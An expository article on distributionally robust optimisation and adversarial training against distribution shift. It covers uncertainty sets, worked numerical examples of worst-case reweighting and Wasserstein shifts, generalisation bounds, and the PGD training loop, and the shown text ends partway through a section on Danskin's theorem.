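# Adversarial training against distribution shift: searching for the shifts a model handles worst

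## The game between a classifier and a shift-seeking adversary

A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or customer records, into classes. It learns from examples whose classes people already know. Developers usually test it on more data from the same source, but users later apply it to data from another year, hospital or camera. Distribution shift is the difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on, and it can greatly lower accuracy. Adversarial training prepares the classifier for such shifts by making training a game between two players, which in practice are both optimisation procedures. One sets the classifier's parameters to lower its loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. The other, the adversary, changes the data within set limits to raise that loss.

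### A bird classifier that relies on the background

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a small, controlled example of the problem by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. They labelled each picture "waterbird" or "landbird". Most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

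The background in this dataset, called Waterbirds, is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The four combinations are called subgroups, or groups, and a model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Spurious features also occur in datasets where nobody added them deliberately. One example is natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Crowd workers wrote a common training set for this task, and they used words like "never" and "nobody" mostly in contradictions. The language model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on such data had an accuracy of 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

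Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $n$ for the number of training examples, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the $i$-th input and its label, and $\ell$ for the loss. Every example has the same weight, $1/n$, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry about 1.2% of the total weight, and a network could misclassify all of them with almost no effect on its average loss. In the Waterbirds experiment, the network learned to classify every training picture correctly, including those 56, so its weakness appeared only on new pictures.

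### Three kinds of shift

ERM assumes that future data will follow the training distribution, but this assumption can fail. The joint distribution of inputs and labels, $P(X,Y)$, factors as either $P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$ or $P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$, and researchers name shifts after the factor that changes.

In a covariate shift, the input distribution $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation between input and label, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian doesn't change.

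In a label shift, the class proportions $P(Y)$ change but the distribution of features within each class stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) points out that prevention campaigns can cause one, since fewer people catch the infection but those who do show the same clinical signs.

A concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so the same input should now get a different label. According to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), this is perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because $P(Y \mid X)$ is what a classifier tries to estimate.

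Real shifts can mix these kinds. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large American online retailer that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. The company trained its model on customers who had first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 it launched a "buy one, get two free" offer; no earlier discount had exceeded 20%. It later applied the model to customers who arrived between October 2013 and February 2014. The mix of customers had changed by then, which is a covariate shift. The relationship between one important feature and customer loss had also changed. Large discounts sent by email were associated with customers leaving before the campaign and with customers staying after it.

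The model's AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.676. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random customer who left above a random customer who stayed, so random guessing scores 0.5. A second type of model, built from decision trees, fell from 0.736 to 0.686. Duan and colleagues inferred the concept shift by comparing how a model of the old customers and a model of the new ones used each feature. The drop in AUROC does not show how much each of the two causes contributed. Waiting for better data was not a remedy, because a customer's outcome takes a year to observe. In September 2013 the company had no complete labels for anyone who had joined after the campaign began.

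In Waterbirds, the same change can be a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole picture, putting more waterbirds on land backgrounds is a covariate shift, because the bird still determines the label. For a model that uses only the background, it is a concept shift, because land backgrounds now go with landbirds less often. How much a shift hurts a model therefore depends on the features the model relies on as well as on the data.

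### The objective and the order of play

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces ERM's single average with a worst case over many distributions:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the distributions the adversary may choose from, and $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}$ is the average over inputs and labels drawn from one such distribution $Q$. For a given classifier, the adversary solves the inner maximization over $Q$, and the solution is the worst-case distribution. The outer problem is to choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss. Often $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution within some distance, called the budget, of the training distribution. When the budget is zero, $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution and the objective reduces to ERM.

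Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state the guarantee that makes this attractive. If the distribution in use, $q_{\text{test}}$, belongs to $\mathcal{Q}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_{\text{test}}}[\ell] \;\le\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell],$$

simply because a maximum is at least as large as any one of the values it ranges over. Nothing follows if $q_{\text{test}}$ lies outside the set.

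The minimum is written to the left of the maximum because the designer fixes $\theta$ first, and the adversary then inspects the finished classifier and picks the worst $Q$ for it. The designer knows the loss and the set $\mathcal{Q}$, and so can work out the adversary's reply to any $\theta$ in advance. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, stress that this is a sequential game and that swapping the order generally changes the answer. In one of their examples, one player picks $x$ to minimize $\sin(x+y)$ and the other picks $y$ to maximize it. The value is 1 if $y$ is chosen second and −1 if $x$ is. The order doesn't matter when the loss is convex in the first player's choice and concave in the second's, but the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters.

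This order also matches the order of events in practice. As Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, DRO deals with changes that come after the model is final. Classical robust statistics deals with errors already in the training data, so the statistician can be more optimistic and try to undo them. The game is less realistic about what the adversary knows. A marketing campaign or a new camera can also change the data after the model is final, but nobody chooses it by looking up the model's weak points.

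### When the best average and the best worst case differ

Suppose 95% of training pictures are typical (the bird is on its usual background) and 5% are atypical. Model A relies mostly on the background and Model B mostly on the bird. The figures below are invented, and the loss is the error rate.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on typical pictures | 2% | 6% |
| Error on atypical pictures | 40% | 10% |
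| Average error in the training mix | 3.9% | 6.2% |
| Worst case if the atypical share can rise to 10% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Worst case if the atypical share can rise to 100% | 40% | 10% |

ERM selects Model A, whose average error is 3.9%. An adversary that can mix the two groups in any proportion puts all the weight on atypical pictures, because they have the higher error. Against that adversary Model B is better, with 10% error to Model A's 40%. Sagawa and colleagues use this kind of uncertainty set, all mixtures of known groups, and call the method group DRO. The two models have equal average error when atypical pictures make up about 12% of the data, and Model A has the lower average error below that share.

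The conflict exists only because neither model is better on both groups. A third model with 2% error on typical pictures and 8% on atypical ones would be better on either objective, so the adversary would not affect the choice. In *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) proved that if some model in the available class is best against every permitted reweighting of the training examples, then, under mild conditions, the plain average-loss solution is also best against all of them. When the class is too limited to fit everything at once, the best model can depend on the shift. For example, a straight line cannot follow a cubic curve over a long interval, so the best line depends on where the inputs fall. Their result also gives a practical check: if the ERM model and the robust model have different worst-case losses, no single model is best against every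 shift in the set.

### How large to make the uncertainty set

The choice of $\mathcal{Q}$ therefore decides which shifts the game protects against. Michel and colleagues point out that the set has to be large enough to contain the distributions the model will encounter, but if it is too large, it may include some on which no model does well.

A set of allowed shifts that is too small can lead a designer to choose the wrong model. In the table, a designer who allows for at most 10% atypical pictures prefers Model A and expects no more than 5.8% error. If the true share turns out to be 30%, Model A has 13.4% error, while Model B would have had 7.2%. A set can also omit some kinds of shift. Mixtures of groups, for example, keep the contents of each group fixed, so they omit changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity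 Sets* (2025) tests this by changing which bird species make up the smallest Waterbirds group, and most of the existing methods in the comparison lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. Group DRO scored higher after the change because three species labelled as waterbirds in the original data are really landbirds, so comparisons of scores before and after the shift need some care.

Suppose the set of allowed distributions is so large that the adversary can also swap the two labels. A classifier with error $e$ on one distribution has error $1-e$ on the same distribution with the labels swapped, so its worst-case error is at least 50%. Tossing a coin gives exactly 50% error on both, so no classifier has a lower worst-case error than random guessing.

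Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that a more natural set of shifts fails too. Their adversary may raise or lower the weight of any individual example within a budget. If the loss is the error rate, the model with the lowest worst-case error is also the one with the lowest ordinary error on the training distribution, provided the adversary cannot push the error to 100%. This happens because the adversary moves weight onto misclassified examples wherever they are, so the damage depends only on how many there are. If the adversary in the bird example can multiply the weight of any picture by up to ten, Model A's error rises from 3.9% to 39% and Model B's from 6.2% to 62%. The "robust" choice is therefore Model A, which relies on the background. Hu and colleagues obtained related results for the smoother losses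 used in training, in part under stronger assumptions. Their remedy was to add structure, such as groups of examples that must gain or lose weight together.

That structure has to come from knowledge about the world, which can be hard to obtain. Michel and colleagues note that protecting demographic groups by name requires collecting and annotating sensitive data about people. There is also no agreed rule for setting the budget. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue against picking a 95% confidence level by default, since that number has no particular connection with performance on new data. They showed that for small budgets the worst-case loss is roughly the average loss plus a penalty for how sensitive the model is to the permitted shifts. The uncertainty set determines which sensitivity the penalty measures, so a model is robust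 only relative to the set its designer chose. They suggest plotting average loss against sensitivity for a range of budgets, then choosing a budget by weighing any increase in average loss against the reduction in sensitivity.

### An adversary without malice

This game draws on research in operations research and deep learning. In 1958, Herbert Scarf studied how much stock to order knowing only the mean and variance of demand, and robust optimisation grew into a general method of planning for the worst case (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*). In deep learning, researchers found that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks against these adversarial examples with an objective of the same min-max form as robust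 optimisation, in which the adversary alters each input separately. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, connected the two lines of research by treating altered inputs as a small movement of the whole distribution. They had ordinary changes of domain in mind as well as attacks.

The word "adversary" fits the attacks better than the changes of domain. Kuhn and colleagues call the opponent "nature", and in most of the cases above it represents what the designer does not know about future data. Particle physics is an especially clear case, because physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions and the simulation is only approximately right. Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, imagine a demon that alters the data between a collision and its measurement to confuse the classifier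 while staying hard to notice. They point out that no such demon exists, but the simulation does contain some unknown error, and the demon's damage is an estimate of the most that an error of the permitted kind could do. Physicists can reasonably stop worrying about that kind of error if the classifier withstands the demon. They learn less if it fails, because the real error was not chosen to confuse the classifier and may be nearly harmless.

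## Mathematical results on what the worst shift looks like

For a fixed classifier, the inner maximisation often has an exact solution, which gives a formula for the worst-case distribution. The formula shows which examples or features the classifier handles worst and which weaknesses the adversary cannot find. Both depend on the uncertainty set, since a reweighting adversary only changes how much each existing example counts, while a moving adversary changes the inputs themselves.

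### Weights that grow exponentially with the loss

Suppose a reweighting adversary gives example $i$ the weight $q_i$ in place of the usual $1/n$. The weights must add up to 1, and the adversary pays a price $\tau$ for each unit of KL divergence between its weights and equal weights. (KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another, using the ratio of their probabilities.) With $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$, the adversary maximises

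$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i \;-\; \tau \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \log (n q_i).$$

At the maximum, the adversary gains nothing by transferring a little weight from one example to another. The derivative with respect to $q_i$, which is $\ell_i - \tau\log(nq_i) - \tau$, must therefore have the same value for every example. Solving for the weights gives

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

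For four examples with losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 and $\tau = 1$, the exponentials add up to about 11.25. The hardest example contributes 7.39 of that, so its weight rises from 25% to about 66%. The average loss is 0.675 with equal weights and about 1.41 with the adversary's weights. A lower $\tau$ puts more weight on the hardest example, which gets 91% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 32% at $\tau = 5$.

Designers often limit the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. The weights keep the same form, and a numerical search finds the $\tau$ at which their divergence equals the limit. In the example above, the divergence from equal weights is about 0.37, so a limit of 0.37 gives $\tau = 1$ again.

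Putting the exponential weights back into the adversary's objective gives its highest value:

$$\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\ell_i/\tau}\Big).$$

The logarithm is an increasing function, so a classifier that minimises this expression also minimises the plain average of $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$. Robust training is therefore ordinary training with a steeper loss, $e^{\ell/\tau}$ instead of $\ell$. The logistic loss, common in two-class problems, is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive for a correct prediction and grows with the model's confidence in the correct class. With $\tau = 1$, the steeper loss is $1+e^{-m}$, which is the exponential loss plus a constant. A badly misclassified example with $m=-5$ has a logistic loss of about 5 and a steeper loss of about 149.

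Hu and colleagues proved that, for two-class problems and a differentiable loss, every stationary point of training against a reweighting adversary is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some steeper loss. They warn that steeper losses make training sensitive to outliers. The adversary's weights depend only on the loss, so it gives a mislabelled picture the same weight as a rare but valid one with the same loss.

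Reweighting has a second limit, which is easiest to see with a continuous distribution. Kuhn and colleagues solve the case in which the data follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the loss is linear, with gradient $w$. Within a KL budget $\rho$, the worst-case distribution is again normal with the same covariance, and its mean moves by

$$\sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\Sigma w}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}.$$

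Suppose two independent features have standard deviations 2 and 0.1, the gradient of the loss is $w=(3,4)$ and the budget is 0.5. The adversary moves the mean of the first feature by about 2.0 and the mean of the second by less than 0.01, although the loss is more sensitive to the second. The adversary can only reweight existing examples, and almost none have values of the second feature far from its mean. If a new camera or supplier later changed that feature, this search would not have revealed the problem.

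### The worst-fraction rule

A simpler reweighting set, studied by Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, caps each example's weight at $1/(\alpha n)$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The adversary does best by giving the hardest examples the maximum weight until the weights sum to 1. The worst-case loss is then the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data, known in finance as conditional value at risk. With the four losses above and $\alpha = 1/2$, the examples with losses 0.5 and 2.0 each get weight 1/2, and the worst-case loss is 1.25.

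The same number comes from a search over a single threshold $\eta$:

$$\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)\Big\}.$$

At $\eta = 0.5$ this equals $0.5 + 1.5/2 = 1.25$. Only examples with a loss above the threshold $\eta$ contribute to the sum. Training can adjust $\eta$ along with the model's parameters instead of searching over $n$ weights.

Levy and colleagues also consider a chi-squared penalty, which is half the average squared difference between $nq_i$ and 1, multiplied by a coefficient. The weights then increase linearly with the loss. As long as no weight reaches zero, the worst-case loss exceeds the average loss by the variance of the losses divided by the coefficient. The table compares the three adversaries on the four examples.

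| Loss on the example | Equal weights | KL penalty, price 1 | Worst half | Chi-squared penalty, price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 9.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 9.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 14.7% | 50% | 20.6% |
| 2.0 | 25% | 65.7% | 50% | 58.1% |
| Resulting loss | 0.675 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.29 |

### Why reweighting can leave the choice of classifier unchanged

Training uses a smooth loss, but people who use a classifier usually care about its error rate, which counts 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The worst-fraction rule shows what happens to a reweighting adversary in that case. If a classifier gets a share $e$ of the data wrong, the adversary can multiply the weight of those mistakes by at most $1/\alpha$, so

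$$\text{worst-case error} = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

The right-hand side never falls as $e$ rises. The earlier bird example, in which the adversary could multiply any weight by up to ten, is the case $\alpha = 0.1$. Model A, which relies on the background, has a lower worst-case error than Model B for every $\alpha$ above 0.039. For smaller values, both have a worst-case error of 100%.

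Hu and colleagues' theorem about the error rate holds for any budget defined by an f-divergence, a family that includes KL and chi-squared. An f-divergence averages a convex function of the factors by which the adversary multiplies the examples' weights. All mistakes have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by weighting some mistakes more than others. If it replaces the factors on the mistakes by their average, and does the same for the correct answers, the error stays the same and, because the function is convex, the divergence does not rise. The adversary therefore only has to choose how far to raise the total share of mistakes. This makes the worst-case error a function of $e$ alone, and it increases with $e$ because reaching a given share of mistakes requires a smaller divergence when mistakes are already common. With a KL budget of 0.5, Model A's error can rise from 3.9% to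 about 34.5% and Model B's from 6.2% to about 41%.

With a smooth training loss the result is less complete, because the size of each loss then matters as well as the number of mistakes. Hu and colleagues showed that some solution of the robust problem makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution, under the strong assumptions that the model class contains every possible function and the training distribution is fully known. With a limited model and finite data, robust training can produce a different classifier from ERM, but the result about steeper losses gives little reason to expect that classifier to have a lower error rate after a shift. In regression, the training loss is often also the loss people care about in use, so a steeper loss can protect against a shift, though outliers remain a problem.

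### Adding structure to the set

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to have the user sort the training data into groups, for instance by class, subcategory, or time and place of collection, and to let the adversary change only the share of each group. Under a KL budget, the worst-case weights are still exponential in the loss, but they now depend on each group's average loss instead of each example's loss.

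Restricting the kinds of shift the adversary can make can reverse the ranking of the two bird models. If the adversary has the same KL budget of 0.5 but can change only the proportions of typical and atypical pictures, it can raise the atypical share from 5% to about 38%. Model A, which gets 40% of atypical pictures wrong, then has a worst-case error of 16.3%, compared with 7.5% for Model B.

For a chi-squared budget $\delta$ that is not too large, Hu and colleagues split the worst-case error into two parts:

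$$\text{worst-case error} = \text{ordinary error} + \sqrt{\delta}\times(\text{standard deviation of the error across groups}).$$

Here $\delta$ limits the average squared difference between the groups' weight factors and 1, weighted by group size. The standard deviation is 8.3 percentage points for Model A and 0.9 for Model B, so Model B is the better choice once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.1. The damage an adversary can do by reweighting groups therefore depends on how unevenly the errors are spread across them as well as on the total number of errors.

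Hu and colleagues tested the remedy with linear models on eight datasets, in twelve combinations of dataset and group type. Training against the unstructured adversary gave a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve. Training against the structured adversary gave the lowest worst-case error over groups in eleven and roughly tied with ERM in the other. On the Adult dataset, with the two classes as groups, it cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. However, the test used the same groups and budget as the training, so it measured protection only against the kind of shift the designers had in mind.

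### Moving the data

Reweighting cannot produce a night-time picture if every training picture was taken during the day. A set of shifts that allows new inputs needs some measure of how far an input may move. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the budget limits only the share of probability the adversary may relocate (the total variation distance), the adversary takes that share from the inputs with the lowest loss and puts all of it on the worst input in the whole input space. For a photograph classifier, that could be a meaningless pattern of pixels.

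The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far mass moves. A transport plan carries probability from each training point $z_0$ to one or more destinations $z$, at a cost $c(z,z_0)$ that is often the squared distance between them. The Wasserstein distance $W_c$ is the average cost of the cheapest plan that turns one distribution into the other. If the adversary pays a price $\lambda$ per unit of this cost, then, as Sinha and colleagues set out,

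$$\sup_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(z)] - \lambda W_c(Q,P)\Big\} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(z)-\lambda\, c(z,z_0)\big\}\Big],$$

where $P$ is the training distribution and sup stands for the largest value, or the limit that the values approach.

The left side is a search over all distributions, and the right side is a separate search around each training point. They are equal because choosing a new distribution amounts to choosing where to move each training point, and these choices are independent. The adversary can therefore consider one point at a time, weighing the higher loss against the penalty for moving it. If the designer sets a budget for the shift instead of a penalty, the worst-case loss is the lowest value, over all $\lambda \ge 0$, of $\lambda$ times the budget plus the right-hand side.

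For a linear loss with gradient $w$ and a squared-distance penalty, the adversary moves each point by the $\Delta$ that maximises $w\cdot\Delta - \lambda|\Delta|^2$, which is $\Delta = w/(2\lambda)$. The gain after the penalty is $|w|^2/(4\lambda)$. With $w=(3,4)$ and $\lambda=5$, every point moves by $(0.3, 0.4)$, a distance of 0.5. The loss rises by 2.5 and the penalty is 1.25, so the net gain is 1.25.

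The second feature now moves further than the first, because the loss is more sensitive to it. In the earlier example, the KL adversary barely moved the second feature, because that feature hardly varied in the training data. The moving adversary's shift doesn't depend on how much a feature varied, but it depends on how the designer measures distance, so expressing a feature in different units changes the worst shift.

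For a general loss the result is similar when the budget is small. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, give the approximation

$$\text{worst-case loss} \approx \text{average loss} + \varepsilon \times (\text{typical size of the input gradient}),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the budget and the error of the approximation is of order $\varepsilon^2$. The input gradient measures how fast the loss changes as the input changes, and for squared-distance costs its typical size is the root mean square over the training data. Guarding against small movements is therefore much like adding a penalty on steep responses to the input.

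The cost function also rules out some shifts. Sinha and colleagues usually want the adversary to change only inputs, so they set the cost of changing a label to infinity. Class proportions then stay as they were in training, so the set contains no label shift, however large the budget. A designer who expects the mix of classes to change needs a reweighting set to cover that change.

### Ordinary adversarial training as a special case

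The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues gives each input its own allowance. The adversary may move input $x$ by any $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$, and the objective is the average of the worst losses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Mehrabi and colleagues point out that this is also a Wasserstein problem, with the distance of infinite order, which depends only on the longest move in the transport plan. A budget of $\varepsilon$ then means that no point may move further than $\varepsilon$, so the search over distributions becomes a search inside a small ball around each training point.

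For a linear loss and ordinary Euclidean length, a per-point allowance of 0.5 moves every point by the same $(0.3, 0.4)$ as before. For the error rate, the two kinds of budget can give different results. Suppose four correctly classified points lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 3 from the boundary between the classes. With an allowance of 0.25 each, the adversary can push the two nearest points across, so the error is 50%. If it can instead move the points by 0.25 on average, it has a total of 1.0 to distribute. It uses 0.3 on the nearest two points, and the remaining 0.7 is enough to carry 70% of the third point's probability across, so the error is 67.5%. The error is higher because a shared budget lets the adversary leave distant points alone and use their share on points closer to the boundary.

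In this example, the worst-case distribution sits on five points, because the third point splits in two. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that with $n$ training points the Wasserstein worst case sits on at most $n+1$ points. They doubt that this is a realistic picture of future data, which usually vary continuously. Their alternative charges the adversary for concentrating probability as well as for moving it. The worst case then spreads each training point $x$ into a cloud whose density at $z$ is proportional to

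$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell(z)-\lambda\,c(x,z)}{\lambda\,\epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ controls the amount of spreading. These are exponential weights again, this time over possible destinations. With the linear loss above and squared-distance cost, the cloud is a normal distribution centred on the same displaced point, $(0.3, 0.4)$ away from $x$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the cloud shrinks back to that point.

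### When guarding against the worst shift helps with the real one

A worst-case loss is an upper limit for every distribution in the set, but the classifier will meet only one of them. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the loss in that one target environment. They measure the excess loss, meaning the model's loss there minus the lowest loss that any model in the class could have there. Let $d$ be the Wasserstein distance between the training and target distributions, with plain distance as the cost, and let $L$ be the most that the loss of any model in the class can change per unit of movement. For ERM the bound is

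$$L\,d + (\text{common terms}),$$

and for DRO with a budget $\rho$ it is

$$L\,\max(d-\rho,\,0) + \Lambda_\rho + (\text{common terms}).$$

The common terms are the difference between the best possible losses in the two environments and a sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, with slightly different constants for the two methods. The budget reduces the first term because only the part of the shift outside the set still contributes to it. The drawback is $\Lambda_\rho$, the amount by which an adversary with budget $\rho$ could raise the loss of the model that is best on the training distribution.

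Suppose $L = 5$, $d = 1$, and the model that does best in training has a gentler slope, so that $\Lambda_\rho = 3\rho$. Leaving out the common terms, the bound is 5 for ERM, 4 for a budget of 0.5 and 3 for a budget of 1. At a budget of 2 it is 6, which is worse than ERM. The set covers the target once the budget reaches $d$, and a larger budget only raises the bound. The bound is therefore lowest when the budget matches the size of the real shift, which the designer may not know. If the model that does best in training is as steep as any in the class, $\Lambda_\rho$ can equal $L\rho$, in which case no budget improves on the ERM bound.

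These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for DRO does not prove a smaller loss. Li and colleagues give an example in which the loss is $|1-xz|$, the model chooses $x$ between 0 and 1, and every training example has $z=1$. ERM chooses $x=1$, and so does DRO for any budget below 1, so the two have the same loss in every target environment. DRO and ERM also make the same choice when a shop decides how much stock to order and the adversary may move demand freely within a Wasserstein budget. The steepest slope of the shop's cost is the same for every order size, so the adversary adds the same amount to the cost of each order and the best order does not change. An adversary that reweights the data can also leave the decision unchanged.

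When robust training does change the model, the benefit depends on the direction of the real shift. Li and colleagues measure the waste as the difference between the worst loss in the set and the loss under the real shift, both for the model that is best in training. In the linear example, a shift of length 0.5 in the worst direction, $(0.3, 0.4)$, raises the loss by 2.5. A shift of the same length at 60 degrees to it raises the loss by 1.25, and a shift by $(0.4,-0.3)$, at a right angle, does not change it. The mismatch tends to grow with the number of features. With 10,000 features, a shift in a random direction typically produces about 1% of the worst-case change. Natural shifts don't have random directions, so this is only a rough guide, but a designer needs some reason to expect a natural shift to line up with the classifier's gradient.

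The formula of Mehrabi and colleagues for linear regression puts a number on the price. For a model with coefficient vector $\theta$ and a squared-distance adversary, they show that

$$\text{worst-case squared error} = \Big(\sqrt{\text{ordinary squared error}} + \varepsilon\,|\theta|\Big)^2.$$

Suppose the outcome equals a single feature plus noise, where the feature and noise are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The ordinary choice, a coefficient of 1, has a squared error of 1 and a worst-case error of 2.25 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The robust choice, a coefficient of about 0.42, has an ordinary error of 1.33 and a worst-case error of 1.87. It increases the ordinary error by a third and reduces the worst-case error by 17%, and more training data would not remove this trade-off. Mehrabi and colleagues found that the trade-off disappears for linear classifiers that separate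 two normally distributed classes when the adversary's shifts are measured by Euclidean distance.

Li and colleagues simulated how the direction of a shift affects DRO, using a shop that stocks two products. Running out costs 3 per unit for product 1 and 5 for product 2, and leftover stock costs 1 per unit for either. Robust ordering therefore favours product 2. When demand rose mainly for product 2, DRO could beat ERM, even with a budget well below the true shift. When demand rose mainly for product 1, DRO stayed close to ERM for small budgets and did increasingly worse as the budget grew.

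Another simulation used 500 random directions and set the budget to the true size of the shift. DRO did better than ERM overall, though not in every direction. It saved more on the expensive shortages of product 2 than it lost elsewhere. Guarding against the worst direction can help even when the real direction is unknown, provided that the bad outcomes are costly enough.

The bounds require a loss that changes gradually as the input moves. They therefore cover a classifier's smooth training loss but not its error rate, because the error on a single example jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between classes. The bounds also describe the exact solution of the robust problem, which training a neural network may not find.

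## Mathematical results on training the two players

The formulas for the worst shift apply to a fixed classifier. During training the classifier keeps changing, and there is no such formula for a neural network's worst inputs. Training therefore alternates between a few steps for the adversary and one for the classifier. The theorems about this procedure cover only special cases, and one argument that researchers long used to justify it is wrong.

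### The standard loop

Training against a moving adversary repeats the following steps.

```
for each update of the classifier:
    draw a batch of training examples (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_B, y_B)
    for each example i:
        z_i = x_i
        repeat K times:
            g = gradient of the loss at (z_i, y_i) with respect to z_i
            with a hard limit:  z_i = project(z_i + η g)
            with a penalty:     z_i = z_i + η (g − 2λ (z_i − x_i))
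    θ = θ − α × (average over i of the gradient of the loss
                 at (z_i, y_i) with respect to θ)
```

The step sizes are $\eta$ for the adversary and $\alpha$ for the classifier. The function "project" returns the point closest to its argument among those within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original input $x_i$. Researchers call the version with a hard limit projected gradient descent (PGD), although the adversary uses gradient ascent.

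For the linear loss with gradient $(3,4)$ from the previous section, with $\eta = 0.05$ and a limit of 0.5, an input reaches the limit after two steps, when its displacement is $(0.3, 0.4)$. A third step would increase the displacement to $(0.45, 0.6)$, but the projection returns it to $(0.3, 0.4)$. With a penalty of $\lambda = 5$ instead of the limit, the displacement is $(0.15, 0.2)$ after one step and $(0.225, 0.3)$ after two, and each further step halves the remaining distance to $(0.3, 0.4)$.

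For images, the limit on the adversary's changes usually applies to each pixel separately. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, on pixel values between 0 and 1. The steps add up to more than the limit, so the adversary can reach the limit and still change direction. Each update of the classifier takes eleven gradient computations, ten for the adversary and one for the classifier, compared with one in ordinary training. Sinha and colleagues reported that their version took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

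### Danskin's theorem

The last line of the loop treats the perturbed inputs as constants, although they depend on $\theta$. The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967. Let $h(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss when the adversary uses perturbation $\delta$, and let $\phi(\theta) = \max_\delta h(\theta,\delta)$ be the worst-case loss. In the form that *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (2019) gives, the rate at which $\phi$ changes as $\theta$ moves in a direction $r$ is

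$$\phi'(\theta; r) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta^*(\theta)} \; r \cdot \nabla_\theta h(\theta, \delta),$$

where $\Delta^*(\theta)$ contains every perturbation that attains the maximum. The theorem requires a loss whose gradient in $\theta$ exists and varies continuously, and a closed and bounded set of perturbations. If there is only one worst perturbation $\delta^*$, the formula reduces to

$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta h(\theta, \delta^*).$$

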